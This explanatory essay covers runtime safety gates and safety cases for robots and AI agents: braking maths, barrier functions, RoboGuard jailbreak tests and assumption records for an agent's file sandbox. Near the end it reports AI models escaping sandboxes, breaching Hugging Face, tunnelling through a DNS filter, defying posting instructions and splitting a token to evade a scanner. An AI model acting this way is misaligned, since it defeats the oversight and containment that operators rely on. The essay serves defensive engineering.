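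Suppose a robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its computer and brakes take time τ to react, and then it slows at a constant rate *a*. Before it stops, it travels

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and 0.375 metres while braking, or 0.675 metres in all. A gate that allows this speed only with at least 0.8 metres of free space ahead leaves a margin of at least 12.5 centimetres.

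Now suppose spilled oil halves the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s². The robot then needs 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 0.8 metres, the gate correctly applies its rule, but the robot still hits the obstacle at about 0.87 m/s. The collision happens even though the gate met its specification, because the domain assumption about the floor was false.

Errors in measurement add to the distance. If the distance reading is 0.1 seconds old, the robot has already moved another 0.15 metres. If the sensor can also overstate distances by 0.1 metres, the gate has to allow for that too:

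| Situation | Free space the gate must require |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, perfect and current measurement | 0.675 m |
| Dry floor, with the delay and the sensor error | 0.925 m |
| Oily floor, perfect and current measurement | 1.05 m |
| Oily floor, with the delay and the sensor error | 1.30 m |

The 0.8-metre rule is therefore too weak even on a dry floor once we count the sensor error and the delay. It is far too weak if the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, because the person covers another 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to stop on the dry floor.

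The formula in Or's review also includes a safety margin, and it compares the result with the measured clearance minus its possible error. In the review's example, a robot at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres but can rely on only 0.8 metres of clearance because something blocks the sensor's view, so the gate should refuse the command however confident the model is. More generally, a cautious gate allows an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the measurements. As the measurements get worse, the gate allows fewer actions, and a robot with a dirty sensor may hardly move.

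The gate can also change the command instead of refusing it. With 0.8 metres of reliably free space on the oily floor, it could limit the robot to about 1.27 m/s, the highest speed from which the robot can stop within that distance. But the gate can calculate this limit only if it has data showing that the floor is oily.

### A simple controller that can take over

Lui Sha described a general design for such gates in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture combines a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simpler one that performs less well but can be verified. A switching rule decides which one controls the machine. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

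This design is now called runtime assurance. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines it as pairing a high-performance, uncertified controller with a verified one and switching to the verified one when safety is at risk. The uncertified controller can be a neural network or a language model, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

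The switch to the simple controller must happen before the machine is in danger. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that state onward. At regular intervals, the monitor calculates every state that the complex controller's next command could lead to before the next check. If all of them are recoverable, the complex controller stays in control. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

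To prove this, suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts a command, the machine stays in recoverable states until the next check, when the same argument applies. If the monitor rejects a command, the machine is still in a recoverable state, so the simple controller can keep it safe.

For the warehouse robot, the simple controller only brakes, and a state is recoverable if the free space exceeds the stopping distance. The stopping distance is calculated from the assumed braking rate, so on the oily floor the monitor would count some unrecoverable states as recoverable. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) states a guarantee of this kind, that no collision occurs as long as outside disturbances stay within the range the designers planned for and the speed stays under a cap.

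A guarantee for each machine also doesn't automatically cover the group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) notes that Simplex and later robot frameworks such as SOTER protect a single machine, but a violation can be spread across several. For example, two robots could each stop safely but together block both exits of a room.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

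Switching is abrupt because the complex controller has either full control or none. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes more gently, changing each command only as much as safety requires.

Let *x* be the state of the machine, such as its distance from an obstacle and its speed. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive or zero in the states they regard as safe and negative in the others. The safe set is

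C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

A command *u* passes the filter if it satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Under the inequality, the machine may move towards the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move outwards. If the machine starts in the safe set and every command satisfies the inequality, it never leaves. The function *h* is a control barrier function if the machine always has an available command that satisfies the inequality.

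For the warehouse robot, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable function is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v² / (2a)

If the filter uses α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the inequality becomes a limit on the robot's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ a × (h/v − 1)

At 1.5 m/s and with *a* = 3 m/s², this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | What the filter permits |
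|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.625 m | Acceleration of up to 0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.625 m | Only braking of at least 1.75 m/s² |
| 0.375 m | 0 | Only full braking, 3 m/s² |

If an obstacle first comes into view at 0.5 metres, the filter calculates *h* = 0.125, which counts as safe, and commands braking of 2.75 m/s². On the oily floor the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s². With that value in the formula, *h* is −0.25, so the robot is already outside the true safe set before the filter acts.

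Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. A second model looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. Other software finds that object in the camera images and measures its position in three dimensions.
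3. The software draws an ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand, and *h* is the distance between them.
4. The filter replaces each command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never hits the obstacle if both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. They ran 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects placed in the robot's way. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the robot could move its hand but not rotate it, and from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent when it could do both.

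The theorem doesn't rule out the remaining collisions, because its assumptions sometimes fail. Hu and colleagues mainly blame the vision software, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. Before drawing the ellipsoid, the software discards the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the object's centre to remove errors. It could also discard a real part of the object, such as a handle, which the ellipsoid would then not enclose. The filter also protects only the hand, so the rest of the arm can hit something.

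The filter usually helped the robot finish its tasks, since collisions often knock over objects needed for the task. Average task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent with rotation, but success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. One likely reason is that avoiding an obstacle can leave the robot in a position rarely seen in its training data, where the model behaves erratically. Hu and colleagues mention this as a general problem. They also tried the system on a real arm but report no success rates for it.

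### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. An A320 slows down on the runway using wing panels called spoilers, engine thrust reversers, and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that open fully in flight can cause a crash, so the software let them open fully only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

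The reversers could deploy only when both main landing-gear legs carried weight. The spoilers could deploy only when both legs carried weight or the main wheels were turning at about 72 knots. These are reasonable signs of a landing, because an aircraft on a runway normally rests on both legs and its wheels spin.

The crew expected strong, shifting winds, so they came in fast and banked slightly to the right. The right wheels touched down first, and the left ones about nine seconds later. Until then, only one leg carried weight, and the right wheels slid on the film of water without reaching the required speed. Neither condition was met, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers closed even though the aircraft was on the runway. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, killing two people.

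The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also named the design of the braking systems as a factor. As with Jackson's lift, the software met its specification but relied on an assumption that failed, in this case that an aircraft on the runway has either weight on both legs or spinning wheels. The first condition failed because of the bank angle and the second because of the water, and the same storm caused both.

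A simple pilot override would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also have let a pilot open the reversers in flight by mistake. A better ground-contact sensor would reduce both risks. The accident is also a warning about gates that block by default, because this one blocked the action that would have slowed the aircraft.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a method, *ModelPlex* (2014), that checks during operation whether a machine still behaves like the model in its safety proof. The engineers first prove that a model of the machine and its surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then derives checks from that model, along with a proof that the safety result applies to the real machine as long as the checks pass. There are three kinds:

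- **Controller check:** is the command one that the proved model allows in this state?
- **Model check:** could the model have produced the change between the last measurement and this one?
- **Prediction check:** will the machine stay safe until the next measurement, even if its motion differs from the model by a stated amount?

If a check fails, a fallback such as braking takes over.

Suppose that in the warehouse robot's model, full braking reduces its speed by at least 0.3 m/s every tenth of a second. On the oily floor the speed falls by only 0.15 m/s, so the model check fails after the first tenth of a second of braking. That is too late to stop in time. In the earlier example, where the obstacle was initially 0.8 metres away, the robot would have about 0.36 metres left and would need 0.61 to stop. The team can avoid this by having the robot brake briefly when it enters each aisle, while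 there is plenty of room, and using the measured braking in the gate's formula.

This test relies on the speed sensor. If the robot measures speed by counting wheel turns, and the wheels lock on the oil, the sensor reads zero and the test passes while the robot is still sliding. The robot needs another way to measure its motion, such as a camera or a laser.

Limits built into the hardware need fewer such measurements. A mechanical stop prevents an arm from turning past a certain angle, a slipping clutch limits its force, and a light curtain wired directly to the motor's power supply cuts the power when somebody reaches in. These limits are independent of the agent only if it cannot influence any software that can change or disable them.

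The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of removing hardware limits. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that blocked dangerous settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this protection. The investigation found that one of the Therac-25's software errors was also in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but hurt nobody.

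A hardware limit on speed also makes the other assumptions matter less. At 0.3 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 7.5 centimetres to stop on the dry floor and 9 on the oily one. Mistaking the oily floor for the dry one adds 1.5 centimetres to the expected stopping distance, compared with 37.5 at full speed. The robot also carries a twenty-fifth as much energy into a collision as it would at full speed, but every trip takes five times as long.

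### Robots that take instructions in words

Barrier functions work with distances and speeds, so they don't cover hazards that depend on what an object is for. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing somebody a knife, a danger that a collision filter can't detect. A language model might detect it, but is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore argue for separate checks on plans and on movements.

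*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division between a slow check of meaning, about once a second, and a fast filter on movements. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 1.5 metres between two slow checks, but only 7.5 centimetres between runs of a filter that, like AEGIS, runs 20 times a second.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against safety rules. Its designers write general rules, such as "do not harm humans". While the robot works, a language model uses these rules and a map of the rooms and objects found so far to write precise constraints for the current surroundings, such as a ban on entering a particular region. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't use it to make the model ignore the rules. Ordinary software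 then compares the robot's plan with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that complies.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't establish that the constraints are right, and in their tests, missing or wrong constraints caused the failures. To get the constraints right in some scenarios, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

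Tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. Each behaviour had ten versions of the instruction, and each version was tried in three simulated settings, giving 210 trials per type of attack. An automated attack that rewrites instructions to get past a model's safety training produced an unsafe plan in 92.3 per cent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state and the map, the figure was 5.2 per cent. The robot still completed all of the harmless tasks.

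On a real wheeled robot, the same attack succeeded with all 35 harmful instructions when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The calculation used earlier for Claude Code gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the attack's true success rate with RoboGuard on of about 8 per cent if the 35 trials are independent, and about 35 per cent if the five versions of each behaviour succeed or fail together.

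A rival team got much worse results for RoboGuard. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, compared it with their own system, SafeGate, on household, navigation and handling tasks. SafeGate uses a language model to list possible hazards and missing information, matches the hazards to templates written by people, and then applies fixed rules to authorise the task, reject it or ask a question. The results were:

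| | SafeGate | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tasks authorised, of 100 | 0 | 39 |
| Safe tasks authorised, of 83 | 77 | 62 |
| Hazardous simulated scenarios authorised, of 30 | 0 | 28 |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the hazards tested. Ravichandran and colleagues used instructions that were plainly harmful given the robot's surroundings. In ten of Obi and colleagues' 30 simulated scenarios, the danger lay in missing information, as when a user asks the robot to bring somebody a bottle without saying what is in it. In another ten, the action itself was safe but left a hazard behind. RoboGuard authorised the action in all 20. Obi and colleagues also designed the tasks themselves, and all 30 scenarios were hazardous, so they don't measure how often RoboGuard blocks safe actions.

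Neither test gives much evidence about what happens when the surroundings change after a plan has passed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, for example a person entering the work area. Their monitor detected 61.3 per cent of the resulting violations. This figure depends mostly on a setting they chose, the probability that the simulated monitor detects each violation. When they varied that setting from zero to its maximum, detection rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent.

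The monitor detected people near the robot in only 24.8 per cent of cases, because the designers had switched this signal off in every environment except the one labelled as shared with people. If a visitor walks into an area with a different label, the monitor will not detect her. The label is another assumption about the world, and a cheap sensor at the door could check it.

Qin and colleagues also report that a "RoboGuard-style" system detected no violations during execution, but they built that version without any monitoring. RoboGuard itself updates its constraints as the map changes. In one trial on the real robot, the attacker told the robot to find and hit a person. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, then added a constraint when the robot found somebody.

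In a review of eleven areas of research, from robot models to barrier functions, Or found none that supplies a complete check between a model's proposal and the machine's movement. Such a check would have to cover the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the measurements, the physics, the timing, the rules of the site, the fallback and a record of the decision. As founder of the company STATE16, Or may have a commercial interest in this gap, but the results above support the finding. AEGIS handles distances without checking whether its vision is right, and RoboGuard handles meaning but needs an accurate map.

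The review also proposes measuring the share of unsafe actions that a gate stops while stopping them still helps, which most of these studies do not measure. A gate that detects every hazard half a second too late would score zero on this measure, even though it would score 100 per cent on an ordinary test.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many gates for robots fall back on stopping. If SafeGate detects any violation during a task, it halts the robot and rejects every further action, so that the model can't override the halt. Halting can be dangerous, because a robot stopped while holding a pan of boiling water over a child can't put the pan down.

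Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine and its situation:

| Situation | What stopping could cause | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A drone in flight | It falls if the rotors stop | Land at a place already checked |
| A car on a level crossing | A train hits it | Clear the crossing, then stop |
| An arm pressing somebody against a wall | It keeps pressing | Reduce the force and back away |
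| An arm holding a heavy load | The load drops if the power goes off | Engage brakes that work without power |

The alternatives to stopping can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision, but the software had misclassified this one. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

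Undoing a movement isn't always possible either. Qin and colleagues point out that software can't cancel a physical change and must act again to make the situation safe. In their example, a robot arm undoes a grasp by releasing the object and pulling back. This works if the object is on a table, but not if it is a glass jar held above a concrete floor. In their simulation, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time. Some of the robot's actions had no undo, and the designers had set a chance of failure for the rest.

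In Sha's terms, a state is recoverable only if some fallback works from it. A drone's gate must therefore block a flight that would leave too little battery to reach a landing place, even though nothing is wrong yet. Likewise, a car's gate must keep the car off a level crossing until there is room on the other side.

### Proving bounds on consequences

A gate of the kind described so far guarantees something about commands, and people then have to argue that this prevents harm. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed to include the consequences in the proof itself in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

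- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, one that others can check, that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model

For the warehouse robot, the world model would cover the floor, the brakes, the sensors and the people in the aisles. The specification might be that the robot must not hit anybody at more than 0.2 m/s. Since some uncertainty always remains, the result would typically be a bound on a probability, such as "at most one such collision in a million hours".

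The bound is only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε according to the model, and the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most δ. Then

true probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the guarantee is roughly one in a thousand. As with the gate on the test folder, a better proof reduces only ε.

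Critics object that nobody can build a good enough model of people and open settings. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has detailed enough models or measurements of the starting conditions for the threats people worry about most. Kim and colleagues argue that verifying robots in advance is insufficient where tasks, surroundings and people's expectations are open-ended and change over time. The warehouse model would need to include how visitors behave when they are in a hurry, which the team could not derive from physics.

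Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be complete or exact. Engineers can make it deliberately pessimistic, for example by assuming a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. The safety proof then needs no prediction of what the person will do, though it doesn't hold if somebody runs faster than that. Engineers can also limit the model to a bounded domain where they already have good models, such as an electricity grid or a fenced-off production line. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took this approach in Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple and launched with £59 million.

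The reply is convincing for domains that are bounded, but something has to keep them bounded. The proof for a fenced production line assumes that nobody is inside the fence, so the gate needs a switch that stops the line when it opens, and the maintenance staff must not tape the switch down. An agent with wide access can also act outside its domain. If the agent that runs the line can also send emails, it could ask a technician to go inside, and the world model would have to include the technician's response.

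The results for language-model robots described here are still far from what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The theorem for AEGIS covers one robot hand and one obstacle, and it assumes accurate vision. The theorem for RoboGuard covers whether a plan satisfies constraints that a language model wrote. Neither bounds the probability that somebody gets hurt. The stopping calculation comes closer for one kind of harm, because a team can measure the braking, the delay and the sensor error in its own workplace and say how sure it is of each.

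## Recording and watching the assumptions in a safety case

The braking rate that a team measures for its warehouse robot in March may be wrong by October, because tyres wear and somebody may have polished the floor. The gate would still apply its stopping rule correctly, but with the outdated rate. A team therefore needs a record of the facts its guarantee depends on, and a way to find out when one of them stops being true.

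Engineers in safety-critical industries record their assumptions in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most capable AI models, and equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

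### The parts of the argument

A safety case can be ordinary prose, but readers of a long one have to work out for themselves which test report supports which claim. Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to show these connections in a diagram. It has a separate symbol for each part:

| Part | Name in GSN | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
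| Claim | Goal | A statement that is true or false, such as "the robot stops within 0.7 metres" |
| Argument | Strategy | The way a claim breaks down into smaller claims, such as one for each type of floor |
| Evidence | Solution | A pointer to a test report, a proof or a log |
| Context | Context | The setting and the meaning of the terms, such as the robot's maximum load |
| Assumption | Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without supporting it, such as "the floor is dry" |

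Solid-headed arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet.

### A fragment for the file limit

The claim "no file outside folder D changes in a session" has to cover only changes that the agent causes, because on almost any computer other programs write to their log files all the time. Here is a fragment of a safety case for this narrower claim, written as text instead of a diagram. The kernel rules are limits like those of Linux's Landlock, which allow a process to change files only through D.

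Claim 1 of the safety case is that the agent changes no file outside folder D during a session. D is `/work/mirror` on the Linux machine `build-3`, and a session runs from the agent's start until its last process ends. Changing a file means creating, overwriting, emptying, renaming or deleting it. The argument for the claim covers two cases, since either a process under the kernel rules makes the change or another process makes it for the agent.

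Claim 1.1 is that no process under the kernel rules changes a file outside D. It depends on two assumptions, labelled Kernel and Links. The Kernel assumption is that the kernel refuses every change except through D. The Links assumption is that nothing a process can reach through D belongs to a folder outside D. The evidence is a start-up test and a scan of D for every session.

  CLAIM 1.2    No other process changes a file outside D for the agent.
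    Assumption   Mediation: every process that carries out the agent's
                 requests runs under the kernel rules.
    Assumption   Stronger processes: no process outside the rules acts
                 on a file that the agent has written.
    Evidence     An inventory of tools, services and scheduled jobs.
```

To check that Claim 1 follows, suppose the agent causes a change to a file *f* outside D. By the mediation and stronger-process assumptions, a process under the kernel rules made the change. By the kernel assumption, that process reached *f* through D. But by the link assumption, nothing it can reach through D belongs to a folder outside D, so *f* is in D, which is a contradiction.

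The evidence doesn't turn the assumptions into established facts, since an administrator could add a mount to D after the scan. So the team leaves the four statements marked as assumptions and keeps a record for each:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A list of every tool and service the agent can call, and an attempt to write outside D through each | The engineer who maintains the harness | The harness loads a tool that isn't on the list | Refuse to start sessions until someone has tested the tool |
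| Links | A scan of D for mounts and for files with a second name elsewhere, before each session | The machine's administrator | A later scan finds one | Stop the agent and compare the outside files with the backup |
| Kernel | A test in which a restricted process tries to overwrite, empty and delete a decoy file outside D | Whoever installs the machine's updates | The decoy changes, or a published flaw affects this kernel | Run no sessions until there is a repaired kernel |
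| Stronger processes | A list of the jobs and services that read D | The project's lead developer | The system log shows an unrestricted process running a file from D | Stop that process and check what it changed |

These signs appear at different times. The decoy test runs before the agent starts, so the launcher can refuse the session if the test fails. A scan at the end of a session finds a new mount only after the agent may have written through it, so the scan helps the team restore files but doesn't protect them. If that is too late, the launcher can watch for new mounts throughout the session and stop the agent when one appears.

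The owner also needs the authority to carry out the response. If an administrator reads about a kernel flaw on Friday evening but has to wait until Monday for permission to stop the developers' agents, they can't keep the claim true over the weekend.

### Writing down the doubts

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that a safety case should also record reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters. The team can refute a defeater, change the case if the doubt is right, or accept any remaining doubt as a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when the team has looked so thoroughly that it can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision. The 2021 GSN standard also has symbols for challenging a claim.

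For the file limit, the record of defeaters might look like this:

| Doubt | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The start-up test overwrites and deletes the decoy, but some kernels can't stop a process from emptying a file | It adds emptying to the test. The kernel refuses the attempt, which answers the doubt |
| The agent could make a web server's settings unreadable by changing the file's permissions | It adds permissions to the definition of "change", and runs the agent under an account that owns no file outside D |
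| The agent could ask the developer to paste a command into an ordinary terminal | It can't prevent this, so it excludes commands that the developer runs and says so in the claim |
| The kernel may have a flaw that nobody knows about | It accepts the risk for test data, records who accepted it, and requires a separate virtual machine for anything confidential |

The third doubt is easy to miss because no software malfunctions. The kernel rules don't apply to the developer's terminal, so the mediation assumption becomes false as soon as the developer uses that terminal to carry out the agent's request.

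A defeater is worth keeping after the team has answered it. The answer to the first doubt is a test result from one kernel, so the doubt reopens if the team moves the agent to an older machine. A reviewer who can read the old entry doesn't have to think of the doubt again.

### Why the file limit doesn't protect valuable work

Even if Claim 1 holds in every session, the agent can still destroy valuable work by damaging a file inside D or records in an online database.

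Going from Claim 1 to "the agent causes no permanent loss of valuable work" takes at least four more assumptions:

- **Copies:** every valuable file in D has an up-to-date copy that the agent can't reach.
- **Discovery:** somebody notices any damage before the last good copy expires.
- **Later use:** no program that later uses a file from D damages work that has no such copy.
- **Other stores:** the agent can't damage valuable work that is kept anywhere else, such as in an online database.

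The first assumption is false for a team that copies its files only at night, so the team has to change its claim to "at most one day's work is lost". It also needs a way to tell which files are valuable, which the developer with the test folder didn't have.

Responsibility for discovering mistakes is the least obvious. It falls to whoever uses the file next, and that person may not know that anyone is relying on them. The team could name someone to check a sample of changed files each week, or keep the copies for longer.

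### Measuring whether an assumption still holds

UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim or something it rests on is probably false, and someone has to act. The number of tasks an agent finishes per day isn't a safety performance indicator, because it could rise or fall even if every claim in the safety case stayed true.

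For the agent with the file limit, a team might use these:

| Measurement | Threshold | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside D that a process acting for the agent has changed | More than 0 in any session | Claim 1 is false |
| Tools that the harness loads but the inventory lacks | More than 0 | The evidence for mediation is incomplete |
| Files that the team can't restore in a weekly trial | More than 0 | The copies assumption is false |
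| Longest time before anyone noticed a bad edit | More than 20 days | The discovery assumption is close to failing, with a 30-day backup |

The last indicator can give a warning before any work is lost, but it counts only bad edits that somebody eventually noticed, so a team that never checks anything would have a perfect record. A better measurement is to plant harmless errors in copies that people use and count how many they report. If they report 16 of 20 planted errors within 20 days, then about one error in five goes unreported for at least that long.

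An indicator can also stay at zero because the logging has stopped. To detect this, the launcher can make one forbidden attempt on the decoy in every session. The log should then contain at least one refusal per session. If a session has none, either the kernel rules or the log isn't working.

### Allowing less when conditions change

A team sometimes has options between running the agent as usual and switching it off. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes contracts between the layers of a system. Each layer guarantees a property with some probability if its assumption holds, and the next layer assumes that property. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules, the second compares the current surroundings with those the designers certified, and the third controls the movement.

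The middle layer also sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. When conditions worsen, it may tighten these limits but not loosen them. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to another is badly lit but still within the certified range, so the robot may go there if it stays below a set speed.

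For the file agent, the same idea could look like this:

| What has changed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| The system log arrives ten minutes late | Work in sessions of five minutes, with a check of the complete log before the next one |
| The scan finds a mount inside D | Work on a fresh copy on another machine |
| The decoy test fails | Suggest changes as text, with no tools |

If the three layers meet their contracts with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all of them do is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. With 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, that is 0.965. The bound holds even if the layers' failures are correlated, but only if the three probabilities are accurate for current conditions. Probabilities the team measured last year, with other users and tasks, may no longer be accurate. The paper lists how contracts should degrade under such drift as an open problem,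 so a rule like "no tools if the decoy test fails" is easier to defend at present than a recalculated probability.

### After a new model, tool or setting

Research has concentrated on how well agents behave in tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern, and put 105 under behaviour but only 14 under whether a result stays valid over time. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of published work, not its quality. The paper recommends that teams keep refreshing their evidence after deployment, because the agent is updated and its memory and the work around it change.

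A new model can undermine evidence about the software around it, even if that software hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of the sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub.

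Suppose the safety case for that sandbox had cited 5,000 earlier sessions without an escape. There were no escapes partly because the agents gave up, and nobody would have thought to record that as an assumption. Unlike a proof about the gate, this evidence applies only to the old model. The team should let the new model try to break out of a test copy of the sandbox before giving it real work.

A new database tool mainly affects the assumptions about mediation and other stores. Moving from one developer's laptop to a shared server affects the assumptions about links and stronger processes, because the server also has other people's mounts and nightly jobs. If the record lists which assumptions each kind of change reopens, the team can recheck only those.

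### The assumptions that failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

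Several of the guidelines would fit into the record of assumptions above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking one's own sandboxes with models from the current training run, recording agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite, and setting up alerts that pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company that lets a coding agent work on the company's files can use the methods but can't cite the guidelines as covering its case.

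Two isolation failures had come before them. In July, agents escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI and went on to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. As failed assumptions, they look like this:

| Assumption | What happened |
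|---|---|
| Agents can't leave the sandbox | In July they left it and later broke into another company's systems |
| The DNS filter stops contact with the internet | In September a model in training got through it |
| A serious alert stops the run | In September the run went on until somebody stopped it by hand |

The last row shows that the "response" column of a record contains assumptions too. The alert worked. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language report, says it came within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't happen, people were unsure whether to stop the run at all, and ending it took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report.

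In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It still relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain of the model's behaviour then.

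How much several layers improve on one depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the sandbox fails in one run in 100 and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 1,000. If the models that can get out of the sandbox are also the ones that can fool the monitor, it could be as many as one in 100. OpenAI's long-running model gives some reason to worry that layers will fail together. When a scanner blocked its attempt to use a login token, the model split the token into two pieces and joined them while the program ran, so the whole string never appeared in what the scanner checked. The model openly described what it was doing, which would have helped a monitor that reads its comments.

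### What harm fits inside each delay

OpenAI announced a further safeguard on 9 November, a central service called Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. If someone has ordered the job to stop, it gets no more output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the check isn't in each experiment's code because researchers write that code in many places and change it often, whereas all research output passes through a few shared programs. If Control Room fails, those programs refuse every request.

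The assumption here is again complete mediation. Diario TI reports that OpenAI checks it by continuously searching for model software that runs without Control Room. A reviewer would want to know how many cases those searches have found.

Each research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. This requirement came six weeks after OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, so the approved documents may well fall short of what an aviation engineer would call a safety case.

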